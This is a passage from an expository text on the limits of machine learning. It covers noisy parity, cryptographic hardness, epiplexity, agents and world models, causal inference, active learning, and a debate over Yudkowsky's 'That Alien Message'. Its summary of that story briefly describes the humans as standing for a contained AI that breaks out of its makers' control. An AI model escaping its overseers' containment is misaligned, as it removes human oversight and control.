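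*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports a widespread belief that learning a noisy parity on *n* bits, *k* of which matter, takes a number of steps that grows as *n* raised to a power proportional to *k*. Nobody has found a method that avoids this kind of growth, even though the data needed grow only as *k* log *n*. Michael Alekhnovich first stated the conjecture explicitly in 2003, and cryptographers have since built several schemes on it.

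It remains a belief, and some of the evidence for gaps of this kind is shaky. Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, studies a related problem in which each example involves only a few bits but the hidden pattern covers all of them. Elimination works there too if fewer than about one label in *n* is wrong. The note widens the known range of noise levels and sample sizes for which a fast algorithm exists, using a connection to a 2009 paper that Bangachev found with the help of AI. Bangachev also points out that the low-degree method, a standard way of predicting which problems are hard, wrongly predicts that cases these simple algorithms solve are hard.

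### Learners that use only averages

Firmer results exist for learners restricted to the *statistical query* model, which the computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced. The learner chooses a quantity that can be calculated from an example and its label, and receives the average of that quantity over all possible examples, to within a small error. It never sees individual examples.

For parities, such averages don't show whether a guess is partly right. Suppose only positions 3 and 8 matter. The label is odd half the time whether bit 3 is 0 or 1, because bit 8 is still random, so position 3 looks as irrelevant as position 50. In the ten-position problem, every guess except the complete correct set matches exactly half of the labels, even a guess with nine correct positions.

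The learner can't approach the answer gradually, so it needs on the order of *n*^*k* queries. This bound depends on no unproved assumption, but it applies only to learners that rely on averages. Gaussian elimination avoids the bound by combining particular examples. In 2003 Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a method that does somewhat better than the bound even with noisy labels. Their method looks for groups of examples whose bits cancel out, but it still takes nearly exponential time for parities over many positions.

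### Gradient descent on parities

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes a slight adjustment to all the parameters in the direction that most reduces the average error on a batch of examples. Because it relies on these averages, gradient descent is close to a statistical query learner, so it should have difficulty learning parities.

In 2022, Barak and colleagues trained small networks on strings of *n* = 10, 20 or 30 bits, where the answer depended on only *k* = 2, 3 or 4 of them. They combined 15 main network designs with three ways of setting the initial parameters and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. Every combination they tried had some learning rate at which at least a fifth of its runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of *n*, with an exponent that increased with *k*, so the networks came close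 to the limit for learners that use averages. In the hardest case, four positions out of 30, there are 27,405 candidate sets of positions, and identifying the right one takes about 15 bits of evidence.

Accuracy typically stayed near chance for most of the training and then rose abruptly. According to the analysis by Barak and colleagues, the gradient at the start of training is slightly different for the positions that matter, so their weights slowly pull away from the rest while the error rate barely changes. This explains the pattern better than random guessing, which would sometimes succeed almost immediately, as none of a million runs did. For longer strings, the number of steps grew faster than the initial trend.

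The statistical query bound implies that for every learner *some* parity is hard, but it doesn't explain why gradient descent fails in practice on the parity of all the bits, a single function that the experimenter could specify in advance. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, analyzed this case for networks with one hidden layer of standard units, random initial weights and a little random noise in each step. Such a network can represent the parity of *s* bits exactly with only *s* + 1 hidden units. But they proved that unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in *s*, gradient descent almost certainly ends with a correlation between output and label below e^(−*s*/18).

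This happens because the gradient is exponentially small for nearly all weights, so the noise in each step swamps it and the weights wander at random. The theorem assumes uniformly random input bits and a simple measure of error. It also applies only to parities of many bits. For ten bits, e^(−*s*/18) is about 0.57, which hardly restricts anything, while for 180 bits it is about 0.00005. The theorem is therefore consistent with the successes on four-bit parities.

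Gradient descent can learn any parity if the network and its starting point are specially designed for the task. Shoshani and Shamir cite work by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon in which such a design makes training carry out Gaussian elimination, a method the designer had to know already.

### Rules as hard to learn as a cipher is to break

Kearns and Leslie Valiant found an argument that covers every fast learner, whatever its method. In a public-key cipher such as RSA, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but decrypting the message requires a secret key. An attacker can therefore encrypt millions of random messages and pair each scrambled text with its original. If a fast learner could infer from these examples how to recover even one bit of a new message, the attacker could use it to break the cipher. So if the cipher is secure, no fast learner can learn its decryption rule.

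The attacker has enough evidence. A 2,048-bit secret key allows at most 2^2048 decryption rules, so by the formula for finite classes, about 140,000 examples are enough to identify a rule with 1 percent error. In RSA, the published key alone determines the secret key, which follows from the prime factors of a published number. But the attacker lacks a fast way to find those factors.

Decryption is also a fairly simple operation, so the argument extends to any class of rules rich enough to express it. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) reviews the results obtained this way. Kearns and Valiant applied the argument to finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move between a limited number of states, and end with a yes or a no. They showed that learning automata of moderate size from examples is at least as hard as breaking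 RSA. In 2006 Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used the difficulty of a lattice problem to derive a similar result for rules that combine many linear thresholds, and hence for neural networks with one hidden layer.

Daniely and Vardi start from *pseudorandom generators*, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from coin tosses. They assume that such generators exist even when each output bit depends on only a small, fixed number of seed bits. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all networks with one hidden layer, even if the number of hidden units grows extremely slowly with the size of the input. This holds even if the algorithm can output any program as its hypothesis, so a larger hypothesis class doesn't help.

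All these limits rest on unproven assumptions. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. A learner could then quickly find a small program that fits its data whenever one exists, and none of the limits would hold. Proving any of them without such assumptions would therefore prove that P does not equal NP.

### Two assumptions about hardness in 2026

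In October 2026 OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes as widely believed. The hypothesis held that the number of steps needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. OpenAI's algorithm takes subexponential time, and a machine-checked proof in the Lean language confirms that it refutes the hypothesis. The algorithm isn't polynomial, so P versus NP remains open, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains. The result also doesn't contradict Daniely and Vardi's theorems, which exclude only polynomial-time learners. But it clearly shows that experts can trust a hardness assumption for decades and be wrong.

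The following month's results on lattices bear more directly on learning. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical hard problem is to find the grid point closest to the origin, other than the origin itself. A related problem, learning with errors, resembles noisy parity. The task is to solve linear equations that are slightly wrong, in arithmetic that wraps around at some number larger than two. Many practical ciphers use *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic regularities make them more efficient. Ryan (2026) reports in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that, until now, the most practical attacks ignored that structure.

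On November 30 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with its Claude models, that exploits the structure. For some structured lattices of size *n*, it takes about *n*^(log *n*) steps, ignoring constants in the exponent. With *n* = 1,000 and base-2 logarithms, that would be about 10^30, compared with 10^301 for 2^*n*. But the constants matter in practice, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that using the algorithm to attack even the smallest versions of the current US standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations.

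Klivans and Sherstov's theorem relies on lattices in general, which need not have any such structure. Anthropic found no faster attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or otherwise, and the review group considers its other findings meaningful evidence that systems built on them are secure. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic became less confident in the long-term security of structured lattices and more confident in unstructured ones. The assumption behind the theorem is therefore slightly better supported than it was before November. The November algorithm also does not affect noisy parity.

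The type of computer matters too. A large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly and so break RSA, and Kearns and Valiant's starting assumption would then no longer hold. A learner with such a machine might therefore learn rules that no ordinary computer can learn efficiently, though it would still need a new algorithm for problems on unstructured lattices.

### Information that a bounded learner can use

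Classical information theory doesn't register any of these differences. One of its basic results, the *data-processing inequality*, covers any case in which a learner has data *Y* about some unknown *X* and calculates *Z* from *Y* alone. Writing *I* for the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another on average, it states that

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Processing data can't add information about the world that the data lacked. In the parity problem, 110 noise-free examples already contain all 44 bits about the hidden positions, and the output of Gaussian elimination contains the same 44. But a person who has the ten positions can label a new string in seconds, which is hard to do from the raw examples. The inequality concerns what an observer with unlimited computing time could work out, so a bounded agent can gain a great deal from computation that adds no information in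 this sense.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three apparent paradoxes in applying the classical measures of information to machine learning. One is that, by those measures, deterministic computation can't create information, yet AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman play from only the rules and its own games, and the resulting network is far larger than the rules.

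The order of the data also affects how much total information an observer with limited computation can get from it, although the classical measures imply that order makes no difference. An observer who has seen two large primes learns nothing new from their product, but if the product comes first, the primes are as unpredictable to the observer as random numbers. Similarly, language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse.

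The remaining paradox concerns models trained to match the distribution of their data. These models can learn more structure than the process that generated the data contains, though this is supposedly impossible. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer with enough time could just run the rules, but one with less time does better to learn about emergent shapes that aren't part of the rules, such as the "gliders" that travel across the grid.

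To measure what such an observer can learn, Finzi and colleagues consider all programs *P* that assign probabilities to the data *X* within a time limit *T*. They pick the one that minimises

length of *P* + expected value of log₂(1/*P*(*X*))

The first term counts the bits in the program, and the second counts the bits needed to record the data using that program. For the best program, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data and the second is its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures structure, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and a million bits of time-bounded entropy. A million alternating 0s and 1s have very little of either.

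The time limit makes a large difference for pseudorandom data. Suppose a secure generator stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The classical entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is at most slightly more, because a short program and the seed reproduce it. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, such output has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. This observer can't tell the output from a million coin tosses, so it finds almost nothing to learn.

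Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods adds up the gap between the network's prediction error and its final level over the course of training. If the error falls steadily from 5 bits per word to 3 over a million words, for example, the estimate is a million bits. This method counts the error that training removes as structure the network has absorbed, and the remaining error as randomness. The other method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions. It gives smaller and more rigorous estimates, but the two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

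In the experiments, running simple rules such as cellular automata produced data with new learnable structure. Some ways of ordering a dataset raised its epiplexity, which measures how much structure a model absorbs from it, and improved performance on unfamiliar tasks even though they increased training error. Higher epiplexity was associated with better generalisation to new kinds of data, which may help explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images. The researchers warn that the structure a model absorbs may be irrelevant to a given task.

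The theory is less developed than the measurements. Assuming that secure ciphers exist, Finzi and colleagues proved only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which is a very slow rate. The definition also limits how long the best program may run but not how long it takes to find. For one fixed sparse parity, a program with the ten positions built in is short and fast, so by the definition the labels have a little structure and no randomness. An estimate based on a network that failed to learn the parity would classify the labels as pure noise. The estimates therefore depend on the training method, while the definition does not, so they are more useful for comparing datasets than for finding the most that any bounded learner could extract.

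### Hard problems and natural data

Most of these theorems, like the lower bounds on numbers of examples, concern the worst case, so they don't show what share of real problems is hard. Cipher designers try to remove every partial clue, and parities on uniformly random bits happen to have none. We have no reason to expect most natural processes to lack such clues.

Small departures from the worst case can make a problem easy. Suppose each bit in the ten-position parity is 0 nine times out of ten, instead of half the time. The label is even in about 57 percent of the strings where a given relevant bit is 0, and 43 percent of those where it is 1. For an irrelevant bit, both figures are about 55 percent. A learner can find all ten relevant positions from several thousand examples by checking one position at a time, using only averages. Barak and colleagues cite several papers that prove neural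 networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs are uneven in helpful ways.

Learning can be hard even with ordinary inputs, though. Daniely and Vardi also proved, under their assumption, that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn when the inputs follow a normal distribution. In that theorem, the difficulty comes from the choice of network that labels the data. They had earlier shown, under a different assumption, that networks with one hidden layer are hard to learn even when their weights come from a natural random distribution. It is still unclear why the data of everyday machine learning is so much easier to learn from.

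In 1987 Dana Angluin found a fast algorithm that can learn any finite automaton by asking questions. The learner can choose strings and see how the automaton classifies them, and it can propose a hypothesis and get a counterexample if the hypothesis is wrong. No fast algorithm can learn every finite automaton from random labeled strings alone unless RSA is insecure.

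## What agents that act must model, and what watching alone cannot show

Angluin's learner chooses which strings to ask about so that it can learn, but most agents act to bring something else about, and it isn't obvious that they need a world model for that. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to what it senses. If he was right, the difficulty of learning a model wouldn't hold such an agent back.

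### Why a capable agent must contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals contains a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and these chances never change. The agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose at random.

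A goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45 percent of the time.

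Let *p* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem states that the agent's choices determine an estimate of *p* with an error of at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of 101 steps and 0.0075 for goals of 10,001 steps. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of 10,001 steps must have a model accurate to within about 0.022.

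The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose pulling a lever sometimes turns on a light. The agent's goal is either to press a red button and then get the light at most *r* times in 20 pulls, or to press a blue button and then get it more than *r* times. A good agent presses the button for the more probable outcome.

If the light comes on in 30 percent of pulls, the chance of at most five lights in 20 pulls is 42 percent, and the chance of at most six is 61 percent. A perfect agent therefore presses blue for every *r* up to 5 and red from 6 onward, which gives an estimate of 6/20, or 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 might switch at 5, 6 or 7, for an estimate between 0.25 and 0.35. Nobody has to pull the lever, because the first button press reveals the agent's choice.

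An agent needs a more accurate model for longer goals because small errors can lead it to make bad bets. If it puts the chance of a light at 32 percent when the true chance is 30, it still makes the right choice in every 20-pull bet. But when it bets on whether 1,000 pulls will produce more than 310 lights, it presses blue to bet that they will and succeeds only about 23 percent of the time. Pressing red would have succeeded 77 percent of the time.

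At the other extreme, the agent must achieve its goal with its very next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect performance on such goals reveals nothing definite about the probabilities, because the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the theorem.

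An agent that bets well on frequencies has to know the frequencies, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. A robot that only avoids walls may still do without a model, as Brooks thought. The theorem also allows an agent to make large relative errors about rare events. And it shows only that the agent's choices encode a model; the agent may never use one to plan.

### Random choices and hidden states

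Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose at random, provided they fail less than half the time. An agent allowed to fail more often could always choose between red and blue by tossing a coin, which would reveal nothing.

The second extension covers agents that can't see the true state. The same error bound holds, even if every state looks identical to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states and an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. After its first decision, the agent can move at random and still do well enough on the bets in the proof. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could perform perfectly while knowing nothing.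 The extension therefore doesn't show that capable agents work out what is hidden from them.

Cifuentes also found simpler bets that work. Suppose an agent would rather bet on three pulls in a row without a light than on one pull with a light, but would rather bet on one pull with a light than on four in a row without one. If the agent is perfect, the chance of a light must be between about 27.6 and 31.8 percent.

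Neither paper gives the amount of data an agent needs to acquire its model. The theorem holds whether the agent learned the probabilities from a million pulls or its designer supplied them. Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world, so every limit on learning such a model also limits the agent.

### Two wirings that look the same

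The model in the theorem describes how one moment leads to the next. Richens and colleagues point out that when two things change together, the model may not show which causes the other. Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent needs this causal knowledge too if it has to cope with changes to the environment itself.

Someone who only watches a system may never learn which parts control which. For example, three lamps in a row might flash together once a second. In one possible wiring, the left lamp is on or off at random, the middle lamp copies it with a 10 percent chance of error, and the right lamp copies the middle one with the same chance of error. In the other, the right lamp is random and the copying runs from right to left, with the same chance of error at each step. A camera takes one picture per flash, which is too slow to show which lamp changes first.

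| | Signal starts at the left | Signal starts at the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three lamps match | 81% | 81% |
| Only the left lamp differs | 9% | 9% |
| Only the right lamp differs | 9% | 9% |
| Only the middle lamp differs | 1% | 1% |
| Right lamp is on after someone forces the left one on | 82% | 50% |

Every picture has the same probability under both wirings, so a trillion pictures provide no evidence about which is real. About thirty flashes with the left lamp forced on would typically give odds of several hundred to one or better.

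This is a version of an example from Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. The paper builds on the work of computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted questions into three layers. The first is about what one would see, the second about what would happen if one intervened, and the third about what would have happened if things had gone differently. An example of the third is whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it, which even a perfect experiment may not settle.

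Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that for almost every system, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the layers above it unanswered. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. The gap between seeing and doing has no exceptions, because for every system there is another that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. More observations or computing time therefore cannot determine how a system would respond to every intervention.

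Observations can leave out much of the information needed to predict the effects of actions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems whose observations have a description of fixed length, while the number of bits needed to describe their responses to interventions grows with the square of the system's size. This is a worst case, but it gives one reason why a model trained to predict observations need not learn what actions would do.

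### When watching is enough

Under the theorem, a learner can still infer causes from observation, but only by adding assumptions, usually as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. If the diagram is correct and no hidden factor influences two of the observed variables, the learner can calculate the effect of every intervention from observations alone.

In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74 percent of patients who take a certain drug survive, compared with 32 percent of those who don't. But doctors mostly give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom found only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease. To separate the drug's effect from that of the resistance, one must compare treated and untreated patients with similar blood pressure.

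| | Share of all patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High blood pressure | 24% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal blood pressure | 76% | 2% | 31% |
| Everyone, weighted by share | 100% | 25% | 40% |

Giving the drug to everyone would therefore reduce survival to 25 percent, from 40 percent if nobody received it. This calculation, called back-door adjustment, works even though nobody measured resistance, because resistance influences the doctors' decision only through blood pressure, which they did measure. If the doctors had also relied on unrecorded hunches about who was resistant, the calculation could give the wrong answer.

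When hidden factors influence both the treatment and the outcome, observation is only sometimes enough to determine the treatment's effect. It is enough, for example, when the treatment works entirely through a measured intermediate step that the hidden factors don't directly affect. Pearl's *do-calculus* is a set of three rules for working out effects from a causal diagram. If the diagram and the observations determine an effect, some sequence of the rules produces a formula for it.

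An agent still needs a way to choose the diagram. Observations can rule out some diagrams if we assume that no influences cancel out exactly. In the lamp example, the left and right lamps are unrelated once we know the state of the middle lamp. That rules out a wiring in which the middle lamp responds to two independent signals from the sides, but it leaves the two wirings in the table and a third in which the signal starts in the middle. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that researchers often narrow the possible models by appealing to expert knowledge. Causal assumptions are thus an inductive bias, and they can be wrong in the same ways as other inductive biases.

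A learner that never acts may still have access to reports of other people's interventions. A medical journal reports what happened when researchers assigned a drug at random, and a repair manual describes what happens when someone cuts a wire. A learner who reads these has second-layer information. The theorem therefore allows a system trained on text to learn about causes, but it limits what the system can learn about questions nobody has tested.

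### What a learner gains by choosing its questions

Choosing what to observe can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, even when the question isn't about causes. Suppose bread burns above some unknown oven temperature, and a baker wants to locate that threshold to within a thousandth of the dial's range. Baking at random temperatures takes on the order of 1,000 loaves, because one of them has to land that close to the threshold. Always trying the middle of the remaining range halves it each time, so ten loaves are enough (2^10 is 1,024). *Activized Learning* (2011) states the general rule for thresholds, which is that log₂(*m*) + 1 chosen labels do as well as *m* random ones, so about 21 chosen labels can replace a million random ones.

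Choosing examples can also reduce computation. In the noisy parity problem from the previous section, with 1,000 bits of which 20 matter, no known method finds the relevant positions from random examples in any reasonable time. A learner that can choose its strings can submit one with a single 1, and the true label is odd exactly when that position matters. If each answer independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, testing each position 21 times and taking the majority answer finds all 20 positions with a probability above 99 percent. That takes 21,000 questions and almost no calculation.

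Choosing which experiments to run may not reduce the number needed. Suppose bread rises only within a narrow band of temperatures that covers a thousandth of the oven's dial. Each failed loaf rules out only a small part of the dial around its temperature, so the baker may need about 1,000 loaves to find the band, however cleverly she chooses. She can use halving to find the band's edges only after her first success.

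Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, report that most hypothesis classes of interest resemble the band more than the threshold. For these classes, choosing which cases to label gains essentially nothing in the worst case when the labels are free of noise. They trace the difference to a quantity called the *star number*. It is the size of the largest set of cases where, for each case, the class has a rule that disagrees with one fixed rule on that case and no other in the set. The star number is 2 for thresholds and unlimited for bands, where the fixed rule could be "no temperature works". A favourable distribution of cases can still make choosing worthwhile.

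Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, proved that when no rule in the class is perfect, choosing which cases to label helps for every class. The main term in the number of labels is multiplied by a factor proportional to the best rule's error rate, so if that rule errs on 5 percent of cases, the term shrinks roughly twentyfold, up to a constant. This saving is useful but much smaller than the one for thresholds, and each tenfold gain in accuracy can still require about a hundred times as many labels. Yinglun Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, recovered the much larger savings under noise for learners that may decline to predict at a controlled penalty, because they needn't use questions on cases whose labels are nearly random.

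### Waiting for the world to answer

Halving uses few experiments, but each one can start only after the previous result is known. Suppose a paint company wants to find the thinnest coat that survives five years of weather, to within 1/1,024 of the range it is considering. It can test one thickness at a time or many at once.

| Thicknesses tested at once | Rounds | Total tests | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
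| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50 years |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 25 years |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 10 years |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 5 years |

Learning theorists count both the questions a learner asks and the rounds it takes to ask them. *Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (2022) describes round complexity, the number of batches of questions a learner sends. Passive learning takes one round, while a learner that waits for each answer before asking its next question takes one round per question.

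A company with enough test panels can move from the first row to the last, but it can't go below five years, as with the medical trial in the opening section. Labelling data is different because more workers can share the job. Zhu gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labelled images, which took 48,940 people more than two years.

An analyst may still avoid the wait by examining old buildings with paint of known thickness, or by testing panels under heat and strong ultraviolet light for a few weeks. Both shortcuts rest on causal assumptions. Old buildings with thick paint may also have had more careful owners, and heat may damage paint in ways that weather doesn't. Checking how well the accelerated test predicts the effects of five years of weather takes five years, unless someone has already done it.

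Some experiments are off limits. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the example of causing stress in pregnant women to see how it affects the fetus. For such questions, researchers have to rely on observation and whatever causal assumptions they can defend.

Waiting slows a learner more in some subjects than in others. A chess program can try out a move in microseconds because it has the complete rules, and a programmer can test a change to a small program in seconds. Where nobody can write down an adequate model in advance, Richens and colleagues expect agents to need some learning on the job, which can go only as fast as they can interact with their environment. No theorem in this section gives the number of experiments a real science requires, which depends on how much the existing records contain and how well a learner can use them.

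## A thought experiment about inferring gravity from three video frames

Existing records may contain far more than anyone has inferred from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer known for his warnings about artificial intelligence, took this idea to an extreme in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008). He claimed that a "Bayesian superintelligence" watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He added that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

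Yudkowsky claimed only that after three frames, general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", and Newton's theory might still seem more likely. He didn't say that three frames could establish either theory.

### The argument from wasted evidence

The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to change brightness, one roughly every second, and the changes spell out a grid of about 4.2 million bits, or half a megabyte. More grids follow at ten-year intervals. After the first, physicists have two main theories, that the grid is a simple computing rule or that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The first 128 bits of the second grid eliminate the computing rule. The physicists revise their laws of motion after the third grid, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. The senders turn out to be fairly unintelligent aliens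 who are running the humans' universe as a simulation, and the humans eventually break out. The humans stand for an AI that its makers think they have safely contained.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using his evidence efficiently. He accepts that a bit of data can be expected to provide at most one bit of evidence, and less if it is redundant or irrelevant. But he thinks people wrongly assume that a limit must be of a familiar size. He notes that a supernova's power is also limited, but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it.

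The story illustrates this view but is not evidence for it, because its author decided that the alien physics would be guessable. Several readers also pointed out that the story's physicists start with thousands of years of mathematics and science.

In 2022 one reader posted a puzzle of this kind, *Contest: An Alien Message*, and allowed two weeks to solve it. According to the *Alien Message Contest Solution*, participants found the short program that had generated the file in two days. One participant noticed that some numbers were half of earlier ones, then found simple formulas linking neighbouring numbers. Another was disappointed that the file used a standard number format. The contest shows that people can recover a short rule from an unexplained file when the numbers are exact and the rule produces all of them. A film of an apple is noisier, and most of its pixels depend on things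 other than the law of gravity.

A reader of the original story asked how much an efficient reasoner would gain. Suppose each observation lets one reasoner eliminate half of the remaining hypotheses and another only a quarter. Starting from a billion hypotheses, the more efficient reasoner needs 30 observations and the other needs 72. The ratio stays at 2.4 however many hypotheses they start with. A much larger difference in efficiency would save much more data, but only if the observations are relevant to the question.

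### What the film can show

Replying to Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal grants that the first few images would rule out an enormous number of possible worlds. Two images of a slightly rotated apple might suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and a third could reveal acceleration. Returns then diminish quickly, because the twenty-first frame contains little that the first twenty didn't. With the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera is hardly more informative than a toy one. Yudkowsky had also named redundancy and irrelevance as limits, so the dispute is about how severe these limits are for this film.

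Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames per second and each pixel covers a millimetre. An apple released at the first frame has fallen about 5 pixels by the second frame and 22 by the third. It is clearly speeding up. But any three positions at equal intervals fit some constant acceleration exactly, so testing whether the acceleration is constant would take a fourth frame.

Newton's law covers much more than the acceleration of falling apples. Under it, all masses attract one another with a force that falls with the square of the distance. Two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons, which accelerates each at about 2.7 × 10^−11 m/s². With no other forces acting, they would take about 30 hours to meet. (titotal's post gives an acceleration about 13 times too low and a time of five days.) titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple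 with 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the force between the two apples. Two apples falling side by side would therefore look like evidence *against* mutual attraction.

The table shows how far various effects would move an apple during a fall of one metre, which takes about 0.45 seconds.

| Effect | Distance | In pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fall itself | 1 m | 1,000 |
| Gravity getting stronger closer to the Earth | 5 × 10^−8 m | 1/20,000 |
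| Pull of a second apple half a metre away | 3 × 10^−12 m | 1/370,000,000 |
| Corrections from relativity | 2 × 10^−16 m | 1/5,000,000,000,000 |

The last row is an order-of-magnitude estimate. In a short fall like this one, relativity changes Newton's prediction by a fraction of roughly (*v*/*c*)², where *v* is the apple's speed and *c* is the speed of light. The apple reaches 4.4 metres per second, so the fraction is about 2 × 10^−16. Detecting a difference that small by averaging over more frames would take about 260 trillion years of video, if each frame located the apple to within a tenth of a pixel and the errors were independent.

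General relativity implies that such a film would reveal very little about gravity. titotal points out that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, with no gravity. Einstein built his theory on the principle that nobody can distinguish these two situations by experiments in a small enough region. Gravity can be distinguished from acceleration because it varies from place to place, but over one metre this variation shifts the apple by only about a twenty-thousandth of a pixel.

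Physicists overcame such problems by isolating the effect they wanted to measure. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls, the larger ones weighing about 160 kg, with a delicate balance that he shielded from draughts. titotal stresses that nobody could carry out such an experiment by accident. A bent blade of grass doesn't isolate the effect of gravity, because its shape depends on both its weight and its stiffness, and the viewer knows neither.

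The classic evidence for general relativity came from astronomical measurements that a film of an apple does not contain. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (titotal gives 38), which is about a hundredth of a degree. Starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers confirmed by photographing stars during an eclipse.

At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and of grass are computer graphics, made by programs that include neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. A reader of titotal's site added that the frames could come from an animation that follows no physics at all.

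### Listing a theory and having evidence for it

Yudkowsky's phrase "under direct consideration" could mean that the superintelligence lists general relativity because the theory is short and natural, or that the frames provide evidence for it. titotal argues mainly against the second claim.

Bayes' rule shows why that idea fails, at least for the apple's motion. Newton's theory, general relativity and the crude rule that everything accelerates downwards at 9.8 m/s² all predict the same pixels, so the film can't change the odds among them, just as the numbers 2, 4 and 8 couldn't favour doubling over the circle formula. The film does count against worlds in which apples hover, which makes all three theories more probable.

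The claim that general relativity would be on the list may still hold. A reasoner that weighs theories by their length gives general relativity some weight from the start, and nothing in the film removes it. But then the film of the apple has almost no effect on the theory's place on the list, which could be very low. If a program for the crude rule is 100 bits shorter than one for general relativity, a length-based prior favors the crude rule by about 10^30 to 1. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could keep track of a theory at those odds, along with a vast number of others, but a bounded agent would need some other reason to single it out.

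titotal considers this weaker reading and dismisses it, because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations. What matters, in titotal's view, is whether the superintelligence could use what it learned from the frames. That seems right if the question is how much an AI could achieve with very little data. Still, a reasoner that already had the theory on its list would gain something later. Odds of 10^30 to 1 take only about 100 bits of relevant evidence to overcome, and measurements of Mercury's orbit could supply some of them. A reasoner without the theory would have to invent it first.

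### What Yudkowsky's defenders say

One reader of titotal's post asked why Newton's theory should be the default. Both theories predict a force that is very nearly Newton's, and Einstein's equation fits on one line:

*R*_μν − ½*R* *g*_μν + Λ*g*_μν = *κT*_μν

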